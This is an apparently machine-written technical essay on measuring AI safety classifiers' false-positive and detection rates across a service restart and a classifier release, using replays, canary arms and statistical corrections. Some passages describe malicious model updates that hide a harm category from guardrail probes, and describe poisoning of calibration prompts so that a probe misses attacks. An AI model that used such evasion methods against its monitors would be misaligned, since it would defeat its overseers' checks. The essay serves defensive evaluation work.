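Even careful reviewers make mistakes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated evaluator's verdicts with human labels on whether a prompt had got round a model's safeguards. The two disagreed on 84 responses. Reviewers who saw only the request and the response then relabelled these and overturned the original human label in 18 cases. Two of the evaluator's 10 apparent false positives were correct flags, and 16 of its 74 apparent misses were not misses. But rechecking only the disagreements could only make the evaluator look better, because any mistake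 it shared with the first human reviewer stayed hidden. In a before-and-after comparison, a second reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the undisputed labels.

If an AI grader labels the requests, the same version should label both periods, even if that means relabelling old requests that an earlier version labelled. The engineers should also allow the same time for late evidence in both periods. If they include appeals that arrived within 14 days for the old period, they must wait 14 days for the new one and ignore anything that arrived later in either.

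### Requests, sessions or users

The answer can also depend on whether the engineers count mistaken flags or the people who receive them. In the invented service, a restart alone cuts the mistaken flags on users with high risk scores from 1,000 to 400. Suppose these flags fall on the same 100 people in both periods, ten each before the restart and four each after. In each period, the other 1,000 mistaken flags fall on 1,000 other people, one each. The false-positive rate per request drops from 1.00% to 0.70%, but the number of people with at least one mistaken flag stays at 1,100.

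OpenAI's developer documentation describes a system that mixes these units. OpenAI classifies individual requests to GPT-5, but it acts against an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds. Developers can also attach an identifier to each of their users. If OpenAI blocks an identifier, every later request from that user fails. Wrongly blocking one user could therefore count as one false positive or as hundreds, depending on whether the measurement counts users or requests.

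Published comparisons sometimes use different units for the two rates. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system refused 0.05% of queries, while the 0.38% for the earlier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations. A conversation with several queries has several chances of a refusal. If every conversation had ten queries and refusals were independent, refusing 0.05% of queries would affect about 0.5% of conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison with their own re-implementation of the earlier design avoids this problem because both rates are per query.

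Before they look at the data, the engineers should choose a unit of counting that suits their question. They can count requests to measure the classifier's accuracy, or users to measure how many people it inconveniences. The choice also affects how much data they need, since one person's requests tend to be similar.

Investigators also need a rule for requests on which the classifier gave no verdict. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological designs for danger, tested how well language models could tell stand-ins for toxins from benign sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to judge 94 of the 200 sequences, including 37 of the 100 benign ones. The paper leaves refusals out of both error rates, so the model's rates cover only the sequences it judged. If refusals counted as flags, its false-positive rate would be at least 37%. Time-outs after a restart pose the same problem. If the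 service blocks requests when the classifier times out, the harmless requests it blocks belong in the false-positive rate. Counting them separately as well shows how much of a rise came from the classifier's own decisions.

### Scaling up the samples

Reviewers usually check a much larger share of flagged requests than unflagged ones, so the engineers cannot pool the two samples without a correction. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a standard correction by Begg and Greenes, which uses the proportions among the checked cases to estimate those among the unchecked ones.

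Suppose that on the day before its update the invented service also received 500 harmful requests and flagged 400 of them, which makes 2,400 flags in all. Reviewers check a random 600 of these and find 500 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. They also check 2,000 of the 198,100 unflagged requests and find one harmful request. Each checked flag stands for four flags, and each checked unflagged request stands for about 99. The false-positive rate is therefore

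500 × 4 / (500 × 4 + 1,999 × 99.05) ≈ 1.00%.

Without the weights, the false-positive rate would appear to be 500 / 2,499, or 20%. The weighting works only if the engineers chose requests at random within each group. If reviewers look at unflagged requests only when they seem suspicious, the unflagged sample will contain too many harmful requests, and the weights will multiply the error.

The detection rate comes from the same samples, but the estimate is much less reliable. The one harmful request found among the sampled unflagged requests represents about 99 misses, so the estimated detection rate is 400 / 499, or 80%. If the reviewers had found none, the estimate would be 100%, and if they had found two, 67%. The false-positive rate would have stayed at 1.00% in each case. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example, where one missed cancer instead of two raised the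 corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. Engineers can get a steadier figure by checking many more unflagged requests, or by testing both versions on a fixed set of known harmful requests, though the fixed set measures detection only for the kind of attack it contains.

### Why the detection rate belongs beside it

An operator could reproduce the fall in the invented service's false-positive rate from 1.00% to 0.60% by skipping the check on a random 40% of requests, but the detection rate would then fall from 80% to 48%. A report that gave only the false-positive rate would make this look as good as a better classifier.

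A combined score such as accuracy can hide a rise in the false-positive rate. Sandoval and Topcu built an add-on that corrects a safety classifier's verdicts when they probably conflict with the operator's policy. Accuracy rose in all six combinations of classifier and dataset that they tested, but the false-positive rate fell in only three, with changes ranging from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0. Their procedure for updating the add-on accepts a new version only if any drop in the detection rate and any rise in the false-positive rate stay within limits set in advance. The same rule would suit a new classifier.

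Counts of blocked harm need similar care. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* states that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they can create friction for harmless users. The tenfold figure is not a detection rate, because it does not give the share of harmful activity that got through. It also does not show how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked.

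### Label errors when false positives are rare

An outside analyst usually has no access to the log of flags. Suppose that such an analyst asks an AI grader to read harmless conversations and mark those in which the safety system stepped in. The grader recognises 90% of the real interventions, but it also marks 1% of the conversations that had none. If the true rate is 1.00%, the analyst will measure

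0.90 × 1.00% + 0.01 × 99.00% = 1.89%.

More than half of the measured rate comes from the grader's mistakes. If an updated grader wrongly marks only 0.5% of the conversations without an intervention, the measured rate drops to about 1.40%. That drop of half a percentage point, with no change to the safety system, is larger than the one the invented service's engineers are trying to explain. At a true rate of 30%, the same update would only move the measured rate from 27.7% to about 27.4%. Mistakes on conversations without an intervention matter more at low rates because there are more of those conversations.

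*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-mark rate) / (recognition rate − false-mark rate).

Here this gives (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 1.00%. But the analyst must estimate the grader's error rates by comparing it with human labels, and small uncertainties in those estimates greatly affect the corrected rate. If the grader wrongly marked 10 of 1,000 human-checked conversations, its false-mark rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected rate anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 1.5%.

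The analyst should also estimate the grader's error rates separately for each period. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models on exam questions, using other models as graders. On biology questions, the graders judged one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. When Fiedler applied a single correction to both models, the worse model came out ahead in one comparison, with high confidence. A new safety classifier could cause the same problem if its refusals are worded differently and are harder for the grader to recognise.

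*The Alignment Veto* (2025) shows how uneven such errors can be. An AI judge labelled 218,901 answers from 26 language models as refusals, but a later check suggested that 36.5% of them were not. The paper uses refusals to estimate what it calls a safety tax. Correcting the labels lowered the average tax only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, but it lowered the tax from 20.5% to 1.9% for one small model whose rambling answers the judge often mistook for refusals.

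Engineers with access to the log avoid most of this because they already know which requests the system flagged, so reviewers need only decide which of those were harmless. If reviewers get 10% of the invented service's 2,400 flagged requests wrong in each direction, the measured false-positive rate is 0.92% instead of 1.00%. The detection rate is still vulnerable to reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of the unflagged harmless requests harmful, they add 1,980 false misses to the 100 real ones, and the estimated detection rate falls from 80% to 16%. A second reviewer should therefore check every unflagged request that the first one calls harmful.

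### Adjusting for a changed mix of requests

Perfect labels still leave one difference between the periods, because users may be asking about different things. In a separate invented case, coding makes up 80% of harmless requests and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Biology makes up the other 20% and has a rate of 3.0%. The overall rate is 1.00%. After some downtime, several biology laboratories are slow to return, so biology's share falls to 10%:

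| | Share before | Share after | False-positive rate, both periods | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 90% | 0.5% | +0.05 points |
| Biology | 20% | 10% | 3.0% | −0.30 points |
| All requests | 100% | 100% | 1.00% before, 0.75% after | −0.25 points |

The overall rate has fallen by a quarter although neither category's rate has changed. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a general way to separate such effects in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955). If w0 and w1 are a category's shares of harmless requests before and after, and r0 and r1 are its false-positive rates, then

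change in overall rate = sum of (w1 − w0)(r0 + r1)/2 + sum of (r1 − r0)(w0 + w1)/2.

The first sum is the part of the change due to the mix of requests, and the second is the part due to changed rates within categories. In the example, the first sum is −0.25 points and the second is zero. If biology's rate had also fallen, from 3.0% to 2.0%, the overall rate would have ended at 0.65%, and the sums would have been −0.20 and −0.15 points.

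Kitagawa averages the two periods because the answer otherwise depends on which one the analyst treats as the standard. The lower biology rate would account for 0.20 points with the old mix and 0.10 with the new mix. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) note in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the method needs only the shares and rates, not individual records. An operator could therefore publish those figures for outsiders to repeat the calculation without revealing anyone's requests. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the approach to any number of factors, such as subject, language and type of customer.

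The engineers must use the same categories in both periods, which is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* explains that the company merged its test categories for hate and harassment and renamed "violence" as "gore" between two of its reports. The categories also have to be narrow enough to show when the mix of questions changes. With a single category for chemistry, a move from hard questions to easy ones would look like an improvement in the classifier.

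The restart should not be able to change a request's category. Suppose the engineers of the main hypothetical service grouped requests by the user's current risk score. After the restart nobody has a high score, so the restart's effect would look like a change in the mix of requests, even though the same people are sending the same requests. Grouping users by the score they had before the restart avoids this. An analyst may adjust for the causes of a treatment but not for its effects, a rule that *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) traces to a 1951 paper by Simpson.

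The decomposition describes a change but doesn't prove what caused it. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease*, which applies Kitagawa's method to death counts, calls the decomposition "arithmetic" that cannot by itself identify a mechanism. The biology laboratories may have stayed away because of the downtime, because of a holiday, or because the new classifier blocked them on the first morning, in which case the release changed the mix. The second sum is just as ambiguous, because a new classifier and a cleared risk score can both lower the rate within a category.

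## Replaying the same requests through the old and new versions

Replay can separate the effect of the new classifier from that of the cleared risk scores. In a replay, engineers run stored requests through a version of the system offline, where the verdicts affect no users. They choose the version and its starting state, so they can test the old classifier just after a restart, a combination that never occurred in the live service.

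### How to run a replay

Before the release, the engineers have to start storing each request's text, the earlier conversation, the time, and any state the system consulted, such as the user's risk score or a cached verdict. They also store the classifier's score, the threshold and the verdict so that they can check the replay against them. The hypothetical service recalculates its risk scores only at night, so one copy of them a day is enough. A service with hourly counters would have to save the counters' values with every request.

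The engineers then install both versions on machines that cannot write to the live service's memory. Both versions load the same settings, word lists and libraries, except where the release changes them. The engineers send one day's requests through each version twice, once with the saved state restored and once with it cleared. Each of the four runs needs its own copy of the state, because flags from one run could otherwise raise users' risk scores in the next.

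Restoring the saved state slightly biases the test against the new version, because the old version's flags produced those risk scores. After a few days in service, the new classifier would have given high scores to somewhat different users. A run with the restored state therefore shows how the new version would behave if the engineers swapped it in without a restart. To see how it behaves with scores it has built up itself, they can first replay the three previous days in order. Suppose both methods give the same rate for the invented service.

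Clearing the state reproduces only the parts of a restart that the engineers know about. A cold replay leaves out the time-outs from the first few minutes, and it may miss a word list that nobody remembers editing. The engineers can partly check the replays against the live records, because two of the four combinations also ran in the real service. The warm replay of the old version should match the rate from the day before the update, and a cold replay of the new version on the next day's requests should match the rate from the day after. If that cold replay gave 0.75% instead of the recorded 0.60%, something else probably changed that night.

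### Dividing the fall between the restart and the release

The four runs give this table for the invented service:

| | Warm | Cold | Effect of clearing the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1.00% | 0.70% | −0.30 points |
| New version | 0.85% | 0.60% | −0.25 points |
| Effect of the release | −0.15 points | −0.10 points | |

The new classifier lowers the false-positive rate in both states, but by 0.05 points more when the service is warm. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. It arises because the stricter threshold for users with high risk scores adds 600 mistaken flags a day with the old classifier and only 500 with the new one. The interaction nearly disappears if the engineers compare the rates as ratios instead of differences, because the new version makes about one-seventh fewer mistakes in either state (about 14% fewer when cold and 15% fewer when warm).

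In percentage points, however, there is no single correct way to divide the fall of 0.40 between the restart and the release, because the two interact. The split depends on which change the engineers make first in going from the old warm service to the new cold one. If they clear the state first, the restart accounts for 0.30 points and the release for 0.10. If they change the classifier first, the restart accounts for 0.25 points and the release for 0.15.

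The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint venture. It averages a cause's contribution over all the orders in which the causes could be introduced. Here it gives 0.275 points to the restart and 0.125 to the release. Kitagawa's method does the same when it averages the two periods. With a third cause, such as an edited word list, the engineers would need eight runs instead of four and average over six orders.

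Averaging the two orders, which gives the Shapley figure of 0.125 points, is reasonable when somebody has to apportion the whole fall and neither order has a better claim, for instance in an annual report that credits several teams. It is a poor guide to whether to keep the new classifier, because that decision depends on what the classifier will do in normal service. The invented service is warm from the fourth day onwards, so the relevant effect is 0.15 points, or 0.147 on average over the first thirty days if the effect grows steadily as the state refills. If the service restarted every night, it would never warm up, and the relevant effect would be 0.10 points. The 0.10 figure is also the right one for working out what the old classifier would have done on the day after the update.

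### The gain from using the same requests twice

Two separate samples of requests differ by chance, and some of that chance difference ends up in the estimate of the release's effect. A replay avoids this because both versions judge the same requests. Suppose the engineers replay 100,000 harmless requests with the warm state and get these invented counts:

| | New version flags | New version passes | Total |
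|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Old version passes | 150 | 98,850 | 99,000 |
| Total | 850 | 99,150 | 100,000 |

The 700 requests that both versions flag and the 98,850 that both pass cancel out of the comparison. The difference comes entirely from the 300 that only the old version flags and the 150 that only the new one flags. It is 150 requests, or 0.15 percentage points. With b and c for those two counts and n for the number of requests, its standard error is

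√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(450 − 0.2) / 100,000 ≈ 0.021 percentage points.

Two independent samples of 100,000 requests would give a standard error of 0.043 points. Without pairing, the engineers would need about four times as many requests to reach the same precision.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether the disagreements go one way more often than the other. If the versions were equally prone to mistakes, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of disagreements in each direction. Here it is 150²/450 = 50, and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. The test assumes that requests are independent, so if a few dozen people sent most of the 450, the engineers should resample whole users instead of requests when they estimate the uncertainty.

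Pairing also reduces the reviewers' work. To estimate the difference in mistaken flags, they need to label only the requests on which the versions disagree, because the others don't affect the difference, whatever their labels. They still need a rough count of all harmless requests to turn the difference into a rate.

Replay can also show whether a retrained classifier is better or has only traded fewer false positives for more missed attacks. Retraining tends to change a detector's scores, so a threshold chosen for the old version may flag a different share of harmless requests with the new one. To correct for this, Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, runs harmless samples through every release and converts its scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.5 always means that one harmless request in a thousand scores as high or higher.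 In a test on card-fraud data, the false-positive rates on fresh transactions stayed within 2.3% of their targets (in relative terms) for targets from 10% down to 0.1%. For the invented service, the engineers could set the new classifier's threshold so that it also flags 1.00% of harmless requests when warm, then compare the two versions' detection rates on stored harmful requests. If the new rate is no higher, the update reduced false positives by catching fewer attacks.

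Lower false-positive rates take more samples to measure. According to Berlin's planning rule, measuring a rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 40,000 harmless samples if the rate is 1% and 400,000 if it is 0.1%.

### Replaying the old version against itself

Before comparing the versions, the engineers should run the old one twice on the same requests with the same state. Any differences between the runs come from the replay itself. In an invented example, each run flags 1,000 requests and 960 of those are flagged in both, so 80 requests get different verdicts. These random flips go both ways and mainly add noise. But they would explain a good part of the 450 disagreements between the versions, so the engineers shouldn't attribute every disagreement to a difference between the classifiers.

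Replays of the old version can also agree with each other but give the wrong rate. If the live service flagged 1.00% of harmless requests but both replays flag only 0.90%, the engineers have probably failed to restore some of the state. They need to find the missing state before they go on, because the gap is as large as the release effect they hope to measure from a cold start.

Systems built on language models can give different answers to the same request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of five random seeds and four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different kinds of answers across runs, such as a refusal on one and compliance on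 another. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely word, the kind of answer varied for 9.5% of prompts. A single run agreed with the majority of the 20 answers 92.4% of the time, and the majority of three runs agreed with it 95% of the time.

The prompts behind these percentages were harmful and the models themselves did the refusing, so the percentages don't estimate how often a safety classifier changes its decision on harmless requests. A change from full refusal to partial help counted as a flip, and the two AI judges that sorted the answers disagreed on roughly one in ten. But the prompts that flipped most were borderline, especially requests for copyrighted text, and mistaken flags also tend to involve borderline requests.

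Rounding can make a model's output vary even when nothing in the model is random. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9% across the set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. The model often had two nearly tied candidates for the next word, so a rounding difference was enough to swap them, and everything it wrote afterwards could then differ.

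A safety classifier that reasons in writing before its verdict can have the same problem. If a classifier only calculates a single score, a small error can't grow from word to word, so only requests very close to the threshold should change verdict. Still, the spread for the models that Yuan and colleagues tested was much smaller on a larger set of mathematics problems, at about 1% to 1.6% for the two reasoning models.

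Traffic can change the rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and that the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. An identical batch gives identical results, but a request is batched with whatever else arrives at that moment, so its result depends on how busy the server is. A backlog after a restart could therefore shift some scores slightly, as could an offline replay that uses larger batches than the live service did.

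Engineers can remove this source of variation from a replay. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an option in SGLang, a program for running language models, that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. The option slows the program somewhat, but speed matters less offline. If the restart moved the system to a different type of GPU, this option may not be enough. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that such methods generally give repeatable results on one type of GPU but not the same results on another, and proposes a stricter method that gives the same results across types.

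A restart may well put a service on another type of GPU, because the software that assigns machines uses whatever is available. A harmless request that scored 0.7998 on the old machine might then score 0.8001 and cross a threshold of 0.80. This effect lasts until the service moves again, unlike the effect of a busy server. Its size depends on how many harmless requests score very close to the threshold, and on whether the rounding differences move most of those scores in the same direction.

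The best measurement of this effect on a safety classifier suggests that it is tiny. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They ran the same model on two generations of GPU, the V100 and the A100. The internal activity was identical at only one of the 17 layers they examined, but the probes' false-positive rate changed by no more than 0.3% of its value on average at any layer, so a rate of 1.00% would have stayed below 1.01%. They tested only one model this way, and a classifier that reasons in writing could behave differently, so an operator should still replay the old version on both kinds of machine.

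### When the model underneath a classifier changes

Shire and Kim's main experiment concerns a much larger effect. Operators sometimes replace the AI model whose internal activity a classifier reads, but keep the same classifier and threshold. The classifier then reads activity from a model it was not trained on.

Shire and Kim trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied it to the model's successor without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of publicly available models with up to 9 billion parameters, and repeated two of these tests with a second set of prompts, for 18 tests in total. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven.

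The share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. The probe's detection rate also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, because harmful prompts received higher scores too. A later update of the same model family had the opposite effect, and the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

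AUROC, a common measure of classifier quality, did not reveal any of this. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how prompts rank against each other, so adding 2 to every score leaves it unchanged, even if that pushes thousands of harmless prompts over the threshold. In the Mistral case it fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, and no other cell showed a larger change. Shire and Kim also applied a published set of criteria for spotting outdated probes that relies on AUROC, and all 18 cells passed.

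Earlier work suggested that updates might also destroy the ranking. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added artificial noise to the model activity that a toxicity classifier reads. A small amount cut the classifier's AUROC from 85% to 50% but lowered its average confidence by only 14%, so an operator who monitored confidence might not have noticed. They caution that real updates may change a model differently from their noise. The real updates that Shire and Kim tested mostly shifted and stretched the scores of harmless prompts and left the ranking nearly intact, a change that is easier to repair.

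Replay catches most of these failures. Shire and Kim sent the stored harmless prompts that had set the threshold through the updated model and counted how many it now flagged. They did this for many layers of the models in the first half of their study. The count detected 93.6% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 1.9% for a rule based on AUROC. It correctly gave no alarm in 88.6% of the other cases. One likely reason for the remaining errors is the small number of stored prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, only about ten score above the threshold, and by Berlin's rule an estimate based on so few can be off by about 60%.

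The same prompts can also supply a new threshold. In the nine cells where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair has three limits:

- It restores the false-positive rate but not the detection rate. In the Mistral case, detection ended at 35.1%, below the original 39.6%.
- The stored prompts must resemble those that the operator used to set the old threshold. A threshold reset on chemistry homework would not give the intended rate for a service full of programmers.
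- Nobody hostile may be able to add to the stored prompts. When ten of the 1,000 were harmful prompts with very high scores, they took up the whole top 1%. The threshold rose above every harmless prompt, and the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful ones.

Setting the threshold from unlabelled live traffic requires no stored prompts, but the threshold can end up too high if the share of harmful prompts rises. Shire and Kim simulated a rise from 1% to 5% between the two periods. The method counted the extra attacks as ordinary high-scoring traffic and raised the threshold, so the detection rate fell to between 20% and 32%.

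Their findings don't show how often updates break a classifier. In the first half of the study, the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved in eight of nine cells, mostly when an instruction-following version replaced its base model. In the second half, it did so in only three of nine. But the halves also differed in prompt formatting and in how the researchers chose the updates, which confounds the comparison. Some second-half results changed direction when the researchers read the model's activity at a different position in the text. With a target rate of 5% instead of 1%, the rate at least doubled or halved in only six of the 18 cells.

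The results also don't measure the effect of a retrained classifier or of a restart. They show that if the guarded model changed on the same night, engineers should treat that change as a separate cause and give it its own replay runs. They also show why the replay needs several kinds of harmful requests. Shire and Kim trained some malicious updates to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack worked in three of five attempts without raising an alarm from either AUROC or the scores of harmless prompts. A small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category exposed all three successful attempts, although Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attack.

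### What a replay misses

A stored conversation contains what users wrote in response to the old version. Suppose the old classifier blocks a chemistry student's question, and the student rewords it twice. If the new classifier passes the original question, the student would have had no reason to send the other two. The replay still includes them, so if the new version flags one, the replay counts a false positive that would never have happened. When the new version blocks a question that the old one answered, the log lacks the rewordings that would have followed. The replay gets further from what would have happened with each step in a conversation, so its results are most reliable for opening messages. Per-user risk scores have the same weakness because they build up from flags on all of these messages.

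Old requests also can't show how a classifier will handle subjects that people have not yet asked about. Sandoval and Topcu mixed ten new categories of harm into traffic that an existing safety classifier was screening. This mostly caused the classifier to miss harmful material, and added few mistaken blocks. Such misses are hard to detect from the flag rate. Engineers can replay recent traffic every few weeks, but the newest requests will always be missing.

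Gaps in the log can bias the result badly. Some services store only the requests they flag, either to save space or because people review only those. In the paired example above, such a log would contain only the old version's 1,000 mistaken flags. The new version would flag 700 of them, and the engineers would report a 30% reduction. The true reduction is 15%, because the new version also flags 150 harmless requests that the old version passed and the log omits. Storing a random sample of passed requests from the start prevents this error.

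Other gaps are harder to fill. A request that timed out may have left no score, and a long conversation may survive only in part. Some inputs come from outside the service, such as a list of suspicious internet addresses that changes hourly. Unless someone saved the earlier versions, the replay will apply today's list to last month's traffic.

Privacy limits which requests an operator may keep. People tell AI models about their illnesses, employers and legal troubles, and many operators promise to delete this text after a set time or never to store it. Removing names helps little if the classifier's verdict depends on other private details, and storing only the old scores is not enough because the new version needs the text. If the customers who forbid storage are mostly hospitals and law firms, the replay will leave out the users whose harmless questions sound most alarming. The engineers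 can at least compare the flag rates of customers whose requests they store with those of everyone else. They can also send each live request to both versions and keep only the verdicts, which avoids long storage but requires running both versions at the same time.

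## Running the old and new versions side by side after a common restart

A replay cannot show how people would have reacted to the new version's verdicts, so engineers also need to test the new version on live traffic. They can separate the update's effect from the restart's by restarting some copies on the old version and others on the new version at the same time, then comparing their false-positive rates.

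### Canary releases

In a canary release, engineers send a small share of live traffic to the new version and leave the rest on the old one, mainly to limit damage. Google gives the example of a faulty release that fails 20% of its requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. Davidovich and Chamley (2019) write in *Canary analysis* that the navigation app Waze expects canary releases to prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

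A canary also lets engineers compare both versions over the same hours. Google prefers this to before-and-after evaluation, which it calls risky. Once the old version is gone, nobody can check whether it would have got worse that day too. A team that releases on a Monday may be comparing a working day with a weekend, and longer tests make the problem worse. A before-and-after test also exposes every user to a bad release at once. Having two complete systems doesn't help if engineers switch all the traffic from one to the other, because that is still a before-and-after comparison.

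Running both versions at once removes the effect of the date but not that of the restart, because the canary has just started, while the ordinary production copies may have been running for weeks. If the engineers of the invented service compared a day-old canary with those copies, they would see false-positive rates of 0.60% and 1.00%, the same 0.40-point difference they could not explain before.

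Spinnaker is Netflix and Google's open-source program for releasing software. Its *Best practices for configuring canary* tells engineers to compare the canary, which runs the new version, with a fresh baseline and never with production. The baseline consists of new copies of the old version with the same settings as production. It must start at the same time as the canary, have the same number of copies, and receive the same kind and amount of traffic. Both groups then have equally empty caches and differ only in version. Kayenta is the part of Spinnaker that analyses canaries, and Kaul and Phillips say in *Introducing Kayenta* that engineers typically start three copies for each group and leave production untouched.

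*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes Google's internal automatic checker, which evaluates hundreds of thousands of production changes a day and passes or fails each one. The checker takes its control group from the rest of the running service, so the canary may have restarted when the control group has not. It therefore groups past results by several factors, including how recently a program restarted, and ignores a failed check if similar changes usually fail it. This is reasonable for preventing outages, and Davidovič and Beyer believe the checker has prevented hundreds of serious ones, but it does not measure how large the restart effect is. They also report anecdotally that canaries have behaved very differently in before-and-after tests than in simultaneous ones.

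### Three groups of users

Kayenta's analysis compares the canary with the fresh baseline. Engineers can use the same set-up to measure the restart effect by comparing the fresh baseline with the untouched production copies. Each group of users in such a test is called an arm.

Suppose that the invented service's engineers leave a random half of its users on copies that they do not restart. They assign a quarter to restarted copies of the old version and a quarter to copies of the new one, started at the same time. Each quarter sends 50,000 harmless requests a day. The arms would show these rates, apart from chance:

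| Day | Old, not restarted | Old, restarted | New, restarted | Restart effect (points) | Release effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.70% | 0.60% | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1.00% | 0.80% | 0.68% | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 1.00% | 0.90% | 0.77% | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0.85% | 0.00 | −0.15 |

The restart effect is the difference between the two arms running the old version, and the release effect is the difference between the two restarted arms. On the first day, the two effects add up to the 0.40-point fall in the false-positive rate.

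Both restarted arms load the same start-up files. If someone edited a word list three weeks earlier, the edit takes effect in both, so it cancels out of the release effect and becomes part of the restart effect. This works even if nobody remembers the edit, whereas a replay only includes the changes that engineers know to reproduce. The untouched arm also shows whether a restart has a lasting effect. If the restarted old version settled at 0.90% instead of returning to 1.00%, the engineers would know that something besides the risk scores had changed.

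The engineers should keep both restarted arms running until they are warm, because the new version will be warm for most of the time it is in use. Spinnaker suggests starting with a three-hour test and no warm-up period, unless the application is known to need one. In *Performing Automated Canary Analysis Across a Diverse Set of Cloud Platforms*, a talk transcript from LaunchDarkly, Michael Graff of Netflix says that a new copy may behave erratically for its first five, ten or fifteen minutes while its caches fill. These times suit many web services, but they are too short for a safety system with three-day risk scores, where a three-hour test would show a release effect of 0.10 points when the lasting effect is 0.15.

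A short test can also give a misleading result if the dashboard's figures cover a longer period than the test. Google describes a 30-minute canary that engineers judge by errors per hour. An unrelated burst of errors just before the canary began would still count in the hourly figure and make the canary look faulty. A seven-day average of false positives would cause the same problem here by mixing days before the restart with days after it. The engineers should calculate each arm's rate only from requests that arrived after the arms started.

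### How many requests the test needs

With 50,000 harmless requests in each restarted arm on the first day, the standard error of the release effect is

√(0.0070 × 0.9930 / 50,000 + 0.0060 × 0.9940 / 50,000) ≈ 0.00051,

or about 0.05 percentage points. The difference of 0.10 points is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to 0.20. The engineers would also need some luck to get even this result. If the true difference is 0.10 points, a test of this size has only about an even chance of finding it significant at the 5% level.

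The probability of detecting a real difference is the test's power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates, the number of requests needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 0.70% and 0.60%, n is about 101,000 requests per arm. The invented service doesn't receive enough harmless requests in a day to fill two arms of that size, and after a day the arms are no longer fully cold. If the engineers needed the cold figure, they could restart both arms every night and combine the data from several first days. Detecting the warm difference, which is larger, takes about 64,000 requests per arm, and detecting the restart effect of 0.30 points takes about 15,000.

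Canary releases are often much smaller than this. Kaul and Phillips give 1% of traffic as an example, which would bring each arm of the invented service 2,000 harmless requests a day. That is plenty to reveal a release that fails every fifth request, but detecting a change in the false-positive rate from 1.00% to 0.85% would take 32 days of data after the warm-up. Enlarging only the old version's arm helps little because, as Algolia's *How traffic splits affect results* explains, the smaller arm contributes more to the standard error. If 100,000 requests were split 95,000 to 5,000 instead of evenly, the standard error of the cold release effect would more than double, to 0.11 points.

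These numbers treat every request as independent, but a toxicologist whose work the classifier misunderstands will collect many mistaken flags, all in the same arm. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

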